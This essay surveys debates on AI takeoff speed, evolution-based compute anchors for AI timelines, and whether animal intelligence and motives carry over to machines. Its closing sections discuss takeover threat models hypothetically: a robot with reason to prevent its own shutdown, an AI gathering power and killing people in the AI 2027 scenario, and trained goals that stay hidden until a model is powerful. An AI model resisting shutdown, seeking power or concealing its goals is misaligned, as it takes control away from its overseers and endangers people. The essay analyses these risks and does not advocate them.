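*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) argued that AI is likely to transform the world gradually. "Takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be faster growth than any in history. His general reason for expecting a slow takeoff is that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have large effects.

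The step from chimpanzees to humans looks like a counterexample to gradual progress, because a chimpanzee is like a slightly worse human but has almost no effect on the world. Christiano, quoted at length in Richard Ngo's essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, answers that natural selection was not favouring the abilities that later made humans powerful. A chimpanzee's success at raising young depends very little on designing tools or passing on knowledge. Selection also doesn't favour traits for their benefit to distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching others even when the group gains a great deal. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology may therefore have gone unused for millions of years because they brought no immediate benefit. Once selection began to favour those abilities, they improved quickly.

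Unlike evolution, AI developers want useful systems from the start. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, somebody should find it early, while the product is still weak, so the absolute improvement will be small. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected something obvious.

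Ngo splits the reply into two claims and doubts both. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. If the reply needs both claims and they are independent, it has a 15% chance of being right, though Ngo does not draw that conclusion. He calls the numbers very rough and says he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

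His doubts about the second claim are more interesting because they concern AI, not apes. Researchers can overlook a good idea for a long time, as most of the field did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. Computers keep getting cheaper, so an idea that would have brought a small gain when computers were weak may bring a very large one if it arrives late. Developers also don't design a modern AI's abilities directly. They set up a training process, which may produce abilities that nobody was measuring.

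Christiano has a fair answer to some of this. His argument requires only that researchers keep judging their systems by how useful they are, not that they be clever, and natural selection never favored chimpanzees for being useful in that way. But the argument then depends on developers measuring the right thing. If they train a system on one task and it turns out to be good at many others, its progress on those others could be as abrupt as any change in human evolution.

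### How much of the jump was culture?

Humans reached the Moon using knowledge built up by many people, not because any one person was clever enough to work out how. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), argues that without what they learn from others, people would not be much more intelligent than other apes. On his account, a growing stock of techniques for cooking, hunting and toolmaking favoured brains that were good at learning, and better learners added to the stock.

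Most species never start accumulating knowledge, because a large brain needs a lot of energy and is worth having only when there is plenty to learn, but building up that knowledge takes large brains. Henrich suggests that our ancestors overcame this problem after they came down from the trees, because life on the ground freed their hands and forced them into larger groups for protection, where they could watch and copy one another. He admits that this explanation is speculative.

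A small improvement in copying can also help a skill survive much longer. If each learner picks up a skill correctly 90% of the time, a chain of learners lasts ten steps on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it lasts twenty, and at 99% a hundred. Ngo uses the comparison between 90% and 95%, from work by Lewis and Laland, to suggest that culture may become valuable quite abruptly as a species gets better at learning. This makes the human jump easier to explain without a large change in individual brains. It also supports the idea that a modest change can have enormous effects, so the cultural explanation doesn't favour only one side.

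A species can go from losing nearly all its knowledge with each death to keeping much of it, but only once. This is Pope's central argument, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, against expecting AI to repeat the human leap. (The "sharp left turn" is a supposed moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas.) Before culture, an animal's learning died with it, and only genes carried information to the next generation. Culture preserved a great deal of learning that would previously have been lost.

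AI training wastes much less than evolution did, because developers put most of their computing power into a few large training runs, while evolution worked through millions of short lives. Although developers usually start each new model from scratch, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that even perfect reuse of earlier work would add little, because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the last. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used about 11% as much as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on).

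Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing. They begin with the culture that our ancestors took hundreds of thousands of years to build, so they can't gain it all at once later.

Yudkowsky anticipated much of this in 2013. He accepted that humans had crossed a threshold by learning to share knowledge, but asked how far past it we are. Speech and writing are slow, and a student may need years to learn what a teacher knows. AIs might copy a complete skill from one to another, or run thousands of copies of their best scientist. "We could be more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it," he wrote. He also gave the best objection, that the first 1% may have brought most of the benefit. But the printing press only made an existing form of communication cheaper, and very large gains followed.

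The closest AI equivalent to the arrival of culture would therefore be AIs that immediately share everything each one learns with all the others. People have never been able to do this, so Pope's point about wasted learning doesn't rule out a large gain from it. But developers have an obvious reason to want this ability, and Christiano would expect them to develop it through a series of partial versions.

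### How the 2021 exchange left the question

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this question in writing over several days in September 2021. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are of little use because their intelligence isn't general. Building a nuclear power station requires mastering many subjects that no animal evolved to handle. Human brains evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans, but they turned out to be able to do physics as well. He took this to show that there is a small change in the design of a mind that brings a very wide range of abilities, whatever natural selection was favouring at the time.

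He conceded that, since people are now deliberately trying to make AI general, we should expect its progress to look at least somewhat different from the evolution of humans. But he complained that Christiano had only shown that AI might develop smoothly, and then treated smoothness as the default to which everyone should return. The complaint is reasonable, because explaining why apes are a poor guide to AI doesn't show what to expect instead. Christiano's confidence in gradual progress has to come from somewhere else, mainly the history of other technologies.

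They also disagreed about the biology. Christiano guessed that humans differed from chimpanzees mainly in the number of neurons, and that chimpanzees were already exceptional. Brains had been growing faster and faster among both primates and birds, so he saw no special threshold between chimpanzees and us. Yudkowsky replied that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and that large dinosaurs could have supported big brains too. If size were the main cause, one of them should have reached human-level intelligence first. He thought hominids had better-designed brains, which made the benefits of extra size outweigh the drawbacks. Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who also took part, pointed out that elephants seem to have far fewer connections between neurons than people do. Cotra asked whether anyone had calculated how fast human intelligence should have evolved if size were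 the main cause, and Yudkowsky did not have a calculation.

This matters because Yudkowsky agreed that the world would be less frightening if more of the same brain produced predictably more intelligence. The argument's first premise, that ape and human brains differ modestly, thus hides the question of which modest difference made humans more intelligent, which the participants could not settle.

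By the end they had at least identified where they disagreed about AI. Both accepted that an AI able to improve itself enormously in two hours would come after one that needed two years. Christiano expected years to pass between the two, with the time required perhaps halving each year. Yudkowsky thought AI might go quickly from being unable to improve itself this much to doing it very fast. They struggled to find a bet that would test this before it was too late to collect, and Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison should not carry much weight. He also noticed that Yudkowsky, who had argued in 2013 for studying causes instead of trading analogies, kept returning to this analogy.

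### Smooth or sudden since then?

The one thing they found to bet on was whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records his own forecast as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. AI reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, and systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold a year later. Yudkowsky had thought this twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally on this question should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one.

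That is modest evidence, mostly about how soon AI would improve. Going from silver to gold in a year is fast, but it is also what you would expect from rapid, fairly steady progress. Christiano's predicted date was too late, though the path looks more like the one he described.

AI has gone well beyond school competitions since then, and whether that counts as sudden depends on what you measure. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices the rise from 5 to 15, but the rise from 66 to about 200 transforms society, even though the rate of improvement never changed. Christiano could cite the steady tripling in support of his view, and Yudkowsky could cite the year in which society was transformed.

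Recent progress is also a poor test of the ape argument, which is that modest changes to a mind can have enormous effects. Leading models have improved while developers multiplied the computing power behind them. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, was a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. Large improvements that come with such large increases don't show that a small change would be enough. The lack of a leap like the one from apes to humans doesn't refute Yudkowsky either, because he expects it only once AI can improve itself well enough.

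### How much can one case establish?

Human brains are a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have similar parts, yet humans dominate the planet. This one case proves that a large jump in ability is possible, so nobody can dismiss the idea by saying that minds don't work that way.

To estimate how likely such a jump is, you need to know how often modest changes to minds have failed to produce one, and that depends on what you count. If you count only the arrival of human-like intelligence, there is one case, and it produced an enormous jump. If you count Alexander's two quadruplings of neurons, one of the two produced a jump. If you count every modest change in brains over 500 million years, such a jump is extremely rare. You can't tell from the fossils which of these an improvement to an AI most resembles.

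The case is also subject to selection bias, since only a species that has made such a leap can discuss it. Yudkowsky replies that this bias could hide a very improbable step earlier in evolution, but probably not one in the last few million years, because the change from apes to humans happened too quickly. If he is right, the leap was not very improbable once something like a chimpanzee existed. It could still have depended on conditions that AI developers will never reproduce, such as the sudden usefulness of culture.

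Setting the ape comparison aside doesn't make a fast takeoff improbable. Alexander reports that Christiano, the comparison's best-known critic, still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

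## Can the length of evolution tell us when advanced AI will arrive?

The comparison with apes is about how fast AI might improve around the human level, but researchers have also used evolution to estimate when AI will reach that level. Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding how minds work, but it took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals. If you could add up all the computation those animals' nervous systems did, the total might be a cautious estimate of how much engineers will need to build human-level AI, since they could in principle repeat the process and can probably improve on it.

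Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made this calculation for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. "TAI" is transformative AI, or AI that would raise the world's economic growth rate about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. A biological anchor is a quantity from nature used as a starting point for guessing how much computation it would take to train such a system. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

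### Adding up the work of every nervous system

The evolution anchor has three inputs.

1. **Duration.** Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first nervous systems to the time when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. In round figures, that is 10^16 seconds.
2. **Number of animals.** Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of tiny worms, are alive at any moment. Cotra takes the middle figure, 10^21, as the typical population of our ancestors.
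3. **Computation per animal.** One well-studied nematode has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and Cotra allows each worm 10,000 FLOP per second.

Multiplying the second and third inputs gives 10^25 FLOP per second for the whole population. Over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41.

Although the aim is to explain human brains, the estimate counts worms because the average ancestor was something like one. By Cotra's figures, the seven billion people alive in 2020 together did about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as all the nematodes. But for almost all of the period there were very few humans, or none, while there have probably always been huge numbers of very small animals.

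The inputs are rough. Six hundred million years is closer to 2 × 10^16 seconds, but a factor of two hardly matters when the number of worms could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Cotra also lists reasons why the total might be too low, such as the computation needed to simulate the DNA of animals with hardly any neurons. The total might also be too high, because evolution was an inefficient way to search for intelligence. Populations grew as large as their habitats allowed, regardless of how many animals the search required, and survival is a noisy test of ability. Cotra left the figure unchanged and let these errors offset each other, which she called a fudge. She also said that she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

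Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, made an earlier estimate by counting insects instead of worms. They assumed 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, multiplied by ten to include other animals, and got 10^25 neurons at work for a billion years. The total depends heavily on how much detail the simulation of each neuron includes. Simulating one neuron takes anywhere from about one operation per second to about ten billion, which puts the total between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 operations. Cotra's figure is close to the bottom of this range. (The range they printed starts a thousand times lower, apparently by mistake.) Shulman and Bostrom thought that a well-designed search could need far less computation than evolution, but they could not say whether it would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

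### How much weight did Cotra give it?

Evolution was one of six anchors. Three of the others assume a neural network that does about ten times as much computation per second as a human brain. These three differ in their horizon, which is roughly how long a system has to act before anyone can tell whether it is doing well.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training cost (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
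| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first | 10^41 | 10% |
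| None of these | More than evolution needed | – | 10% |

These estimates assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, but she was 90% confident that the total compute used by evolution, or less, would be enough. When estimating dates, she treated the remaining 10% as the chance that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

She thought evolution's total was too high mainly because of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft at a professional level. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP, which our worm-like ancestors would have performed in a hundredth of a second. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish.

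To turn costs into dates, Cotra forecast how much companies would spend on training, how fast computing would get cheaper and how fast algorithms would improve. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the results. Her best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. The median moved to 2090 with more conservative assumptions and to 2040 with more aggressive ones.

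### Yudkowsky's objection

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is an imaginary dialogue between Yudkowsky and several generations of forecasters. The first is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and that human-level AI would follow. Moravec was nearly right about the hardware, which arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not come with it. A later character, an unnamed person on the internet, estimates that evolution took 10^43 operations and concludes that AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky thinks both made the same mistake, and that Cotra repeated it.

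Yudkowsky argues that we can't predict when human-level AI will arrive from the amount of computation a brain uses, because brains and chips use computation in entirely different ways. They use energy just as differently, which is why nobody would infer from the brain's power use of about 20 watts that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argues that the comparison based on computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how either one turns computation into thought. How much computation an AI needs depends on how much its builders know, which we can't infer from biology.

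One character, Humbali, keeps asking whether the evolutionary figure could at least serve as a base rate, as a good superforecaster would want. Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist, replies that a base rate has to come from cases similar enough to the new one, and that building an AI is too unlike the evolution of a brain. He therefore wants forecasters to give evolutionary data less weight than Cotra did, even though he drew on human evolution in 2013 to argue that intelligence does not get steeply harder to improve. The two positions are compatible because he accepts evolution as evidence of what is possible, but not as a measure of the resources it should require.

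The 20-watt argument works well against treating a biological total as the amount of computation AI will probably need, but less well against treating it as an upper limit. If re-running evolution would succeed, then 10^41 FLOP is enough, however differently engineers use their computation. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character representing Open Philanthropy makes a version of this reply, objecting that if the estimate is useless, Yudkowsky can't also say that it is predictably too high. He concedes that "there's some justice to that" but separates the two claims. He thinks the biological figures are very weak evidence about dates, and he believes for other reasons that Cotra's dates are too late.

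He does offer a better way to use the numbers, though he calls it a clever argument for people who insist on anchoring to biology. The total computation used by evolution is what you would need if you knew nothing about designing minds, and the computation used to run a single brain is closer to what you would need if you knew a great deal. As knowledge grows, the requirement falls from the first figure towards the second. He estimated that the invention of modern training methods had already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude.

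### Would evolution succeed a second time?

A ceiling of 10^41 assumes that a second run of evolution would probably work, and the first run's success is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, it requires so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them. Either way, every civilization that examines its past will find that evolution succeeded on its planet, because no civilization arises on the planets where it failed. This is an observation selection effect, and a similar one affects what people can infer from humanity's long survival. In the second case, an engineer who repeated Earth's history once would almost certainly fail to produce human-level intelligence, and Cotra's cautious estimate would be far too low.

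How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Suppose a coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. After heads everyone is in one of those rooms, but after tails only 1% are, so heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also favour possibilities in which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

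Someone who accepts the second assumption need not worry about the selection effect, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers like us. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, this difference in numbers multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by 10^1000, which would overwhelm any fossil evidence to the contrary. They acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology without biological evidence.

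With the first assumption alone, you have to rely on facts about evolution that our existence did not require. The best evidence of this kind comes from abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, which split from our line about 300 million years ago, make tools too, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from our line about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to non-human apes in intelligence. None of these animals had to become clever for humans to exist, so evolution probably doesn't need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to one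 like a crow's.

The evidence has gaps for both the early and late steps in the evolution of intelligence. Nervous systems evolved only once, so luck could have played a large part in their origin, or in some obscure feature that the ancestral worm passed on to all its descendants. No other lineage has reached the human level. Humans may simply have got there first and occupied the niche, but a difficult step between crow-level and human intelligence is also possible. Octopus brains may also work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program can't be extended to do everything else.

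Timing helps with the second gap. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. If human evolution depended on several hard steps, each would normally take longer than a planet's habitable life. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they tend to be spread fairly evenly, with a similar gap left at the end. The more hard steps there were, the closer to the end of the habitable period intelligence should appear. Humans appeared after about 0.8 of that period, so with seven hard steps, only about 21% of successful planets (0.8 to the seventh power) would have finished as early as ours. There were therefore probably only a handful of hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one fell in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

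The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should not expect to be the first technological species on a planet already most of the way through its habitable life. We have no reason to expect evolution's normal pace to match the lifetime of a star, so Carter thought it more likely that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than planets stay habitable. The surviving evidence therefore rules out many ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but intelligence could still be rare.

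Existing computer programs are now better evidence about AI than evolutionary history is. They can already see, plan and write, and this selection effect doesn't apply to them because humans would have existed whether or not the programs worked.

### The anchor in 2026

GPT-3, the leading language model when Cotra wrote, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the computation used in the largest training runs has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. Six years of such growth brings the largest run to roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, equal to about twenty seconds of evolution at the rate Cotra estimated.

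Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison should also include algorithmic progress since then. Alexander estimates that compute and algorithmic efficiency together grow 10.7-fold a year, so a leading training run in 2026 is equivalent to about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. This is above Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor and within a factor of 100 of her short-horizon median, but still nearly a trillion times smaller than the evolution anchor.

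In early 2026 Alexander judged that AI could do tasks that take a person hours and would soon do tasks that take a full day. By the end of the year, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Twenty seconds of evolution could not produce an animal capable of such work. The world economy is not growing by 30% a year, so transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, but it is hard to believe that the remaining improvement will require a trillion times more computation. The evolution anchor may still be an upper bound on the computation needed, but it is a poor estimate of it.

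In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons for the change were a lower bar for what would count as transformative, more confidence that training with short horizons could be enough, and surprisingly fast progress in the field, rather than a new view of evolution.

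Alexander attributes most of the error in Cotra's original forecast to algorithms. She expected them to improve by about 30% a year, relying mainly on one study of image recognition, and said she had researched this part of the forecast least. They actually improved by about 200% a year. When John Crox put updated growth rates into a later version of the model, it gave an arrival date of 2030.

The biology made much less difference. Alexander found that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changed the forecast. At 10.7-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the number of worms would shift the date when training runs match evolution by only about a year. The growth rate matters far more. If sustained, 10.7-fold annual growth would close the remaining gap in less than twelve years, while the 3.6-fold combined growth that Cotra had expected would take about twenty-one.

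## Do intelligence and motives carry over from animals to machines?

The more-capable-species argument treats what humans did to other animals as a warning about AI. It assumes that intelligence in animals and machines is similar enough to compare, so that an AI could be to humans roughly what humans were to mammoths. Without that similarity, it makes little sense to call AI a more capable species. The argument also assumes that the motives of evolved creatures are some guide to the motives of trained systems. If motives don't carry over, an AI might be far more capable than people and still have no reason to displace them.

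The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker disputes both assumptions, and he and Scott Alexander argued about them in public in the autumn of 2026. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thinks debates reward zingers, but he stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander (2026) answered his arguments in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

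### Is intelligence a quantity?

In a passage that Alexander quotes, Pinker complains that doomers treat intelligence as an amount of power. He says they place animals, dull humans, clever humans and AI on a rising scale that extends to a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

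Pinker had explained this more fully in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson 2022). He defines intelligence there as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects engineers to produce better and better gadgets, but not a superintelligence.

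Pinker accepts that IQ tests measure something. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. He compares *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful measurement but doesn't explain how a car moves. The comparison is apt, but in making it he concedes more than he seems to intend, because you can predict that a car with twice the horsepower will pull a heavier load without knowing anything about engines.

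Alexander says he needs no theory of intelligence at all. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent again, and at some point they will pass us. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so just below the human level. (He also lists occasions when Pinker doubted that the next models would be much better.)

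Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from Yudkowsky's institute, cite the board game Go as evidence that human ability does not limit what AI can do. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, granted that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, but thought nobody would have a lasting economic reason to build one, since a device that drives a car has no need to attract a mate. He could fairly call a Go program one more gadget, but his picture of separate gadgets fits current AI less well than it fit the AI of a decade ago. The leading AI companies now say they are trying to build systems that can do anything a person can do.

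### What did the animal studies measure?

Alexander also cites research on animals to show that a general factor is not unique to humans. Some of this research compares individuals within a species. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* reports a general factor among cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, and Alexander mentions similar findings in rats. These findings show that some tamarins and some rats are better all-rounders than others, but an argument from species to AI needs comparisons between species, such as evidence that a chimpanzee is cleverer than a mouse.

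Alexander cites a 2011 comparison of 62 primate species by Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland. They used published reports rather than tests, counting how often each species was reported to invent new behaviour, learn from others, use tools, get at hidden food and deceive companions. They then corrected for how much attention researchers had paid to each species. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, and a single factor, which rises with brain volume, accounted for much of the variation.

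A few clever groups may account for much of this pattern. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* describes an earlier count by Reader and Laland in which three groups of primates (chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys) made up 96% of the recorded cases of tool use. Most primates hardly appear in the tool-use data, so the figures can't place them precisely on a common scale.

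Evan MacLean and colleagues directly tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks, which *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes. In one, an animal first learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder for food, and then had to do the same with a transparent cylinder instead of bumping into it. In the other, the animal repeatedly found food in one place and then watched someone move the food to another. Searching the old place counted as a mistake. Absolute brain size was the best predictor of a species' score, and the size of its social groups predicted little.

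Alexander treats this as further support for a general factor across species. But both tasks measure much the same ability, holding back an obvious but wrong movement, so the study can't show that many abilities correlate.

The link with brain size is also weaker than it looks. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reuses MacLean's data and finds that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the moved-food task, and that brain size was strongly related to performance among them but not among the other mammals. MacLean's sample also included very few birds, as *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* points out. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) tested more birds in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, and these three members of the crow family did as well as great apes, which have far larger brains. Chappell (2016),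 in *Bird brains*, notes that larger-brained birds still outperformed smaller-brained ones. Brain size is therefore a rough guide to performance within birds and within some primates, but not between the two groups.

Alexander suggests that the number of neurons may matter more than brain size. That could explain why crows are intelligent despite their small brains, because birds pack their neurons more densely than mammals do. This measure doesn't help with computers, which have no neurons.

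Other results suggest that the difference between humans and apes began with particular skills. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical problems, but the children did much better on social ones. Herrmann's team took this as evidence against the idea that greater general intelligence explains human success. The result fits Henrich's account, in which humans pulled ahead because they learned so well from each other.

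The evidence supports the everyday belief that some species are better than others at many different things, most clearly among primates. It doesn't provide a scale that runs from mice through humans to machines.

### Does AI need to be on the same scale?

Alexander's separate evidence for AI is that, across generations of models, those that translate best are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in these skills. This is true, but it is weak evidence for a single underlying ability. Children's vocabularies and shoe sizes also increase together, because both increase with age. Newer models have usually had more computing power, data and attention from their developers, so scores on these skills could rise together even if the skills had little in common.

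For judging danger, why the skills rise together matters less than the fact that they do. An AI could threaten people by being better than they are at planning, persuasion, engineering and breaking into computers, whether or not these abilities share a cause. Pinker defines intelligence as always relative to a goal and an environment, which still lets one ask how well an AI would pursue a goal that conflicts with ours in the environment we share. Alexander doesn't need a general scale of intelligence, but without one he has to show not only that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 but also that AI will surpass people at the particular skills that matter in a conflict.

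Aaronson had proposed testing whether superintelligence is a coherent idea by imagining a simulation of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it might discover special relativity within hours. Pinker replied that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." He argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a fixed increase in speed helps very little. (If each extra detail doubles the number of theories to check, a thousandfold increase in speed allows for only ten more details.) Experiments would also slow the machine down, because particle accelerators and clinical trials would not run any faster.

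Aaronson thought the argument about search missed the point, because a copy of Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for ignoring hopeless theories. That seems right. The argument about experiments is stronger, but it applies to some fields more than others. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AI has been able to advance in mathematics without waiting for new data because the field needs no laboratory, whereas testing a new drug still requires patients and months of observation.

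The need for experiments would slow an AI, but it slows humans too. It would keep an AI from learning everything in an afternoon, and it makes scenarios that last a few days less believable, but an AI could still become much better than people at learning from the same evidence. The humans who hunted mammoths knew very little about the world, but they knew more about hunting than mammoths knew about humans.

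### Would a more intelligent machine want power?

Pinker's argument about motives also defines intelligence as a means of reaching goals, which come from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote in 2015. He argues that humans sometimes produce murderous despots because natural selection shaped the brains of this one primate species, including circuits that respond to testosterone. A computer would go through that history only if someone chose to subject it to it. He thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto machines, and finds it telling that few of them imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

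One use of species-level data is to predict that AI will be aggressive, and there is a good argument against it. Chimpanzees fight for rank and humans build empires because their ancestors left more offspring by doing so. An AI has no such ancestors, so aggression in animals is no reason to expect it in an AI.

Most doomers agree that intelligence and goals are separate, which they call the orthogonality thesis, but they draw the opposite lesson from it. If any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, a very intelligent AI need not want to rule people or care about them. It might still gather power as a means to something else, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell's example is a robot told to fetch the coffee. It doesn't fear death, but it can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so a robot that plans well has a reason to prevent this. Money, computing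 power and freedom from interference would also help with nearly any large task. Commenters on the forum post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* accused Pinker of arguing about the subject for years without addressing this idea.

The AI in *AI 2027*, the takeover scenario that Alexander helped write, has this kind of motive. In the passage that opens Pinker's November essay, the AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels and kills the remaining people when they get in the way, but it shows no interest in dominating them. Humans similarly wiped out many animals because they wanted meat or land, so the comparison with extinct species is more relevant to instrumental motives than to a love of power.

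Pinker considers the possibility that an AI would pursue one goal at the expense of others, for example by seizing energy supplies without regard for human safety. He replies that a system, like a person, can have many goals that limit one another, and he mocks scenarios in which engineers give an all-powerful machine a single instruction such as "cure cancer". He also expects engineers to build in safeguards as they always have, with the same common sense that went into table saws and space heaters. He expects progress to be gradual, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

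These replies show that instrumental convergence is conditional. A robot that wants to fetch coffee and also wants to obey its owner has a reason to let its owner switch it off. Whether it does so depends on how strongly it holds each goal. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical account of the exchange, Robbins (2026) also attributes to Pinker the argument that machines have a reason to keep people alive because people supply their chips and electricity. In Robbins's summary, Alexander answers that people themselves will hand over control of the chips and electricity.

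The comparison with table saws is harder to defend. An engineer who attaches a guard to a saw can see that it is there. Pinker told Aaronson that somebody must build a system's goals into it from outside, but nobody writes the goals of a large neural network as lines of code. Developers reward some outputs and discourage others, and the training process adjusts billions of numbers in response. The developers then have to infer the model's goals from its behaviour. Those may be the goals they wanted, or different ones that led to the same behaviour in training.

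### Did evolution get what it selected for?

The best-known argument that training can produce the wrong goals comes from human evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. Yet few people try to have as many children as they can, and many use contraception.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, make this comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their examples is the artificial sweetener sucralose. Ancestors who ate energy-rich food survived more often, and because sweet food was usually rich in energy, natural selection favoured a taste for sweetness. Their descendants learned enough chemistry to make sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. The taste had led people to energy-rich food until they became capable enough to satisfy it in another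 way. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to go wrong like this. A model could learn to want something that merely accompanied good behaviour in training, and this might stay hidden until the model was powerful enough to get what it wanted.

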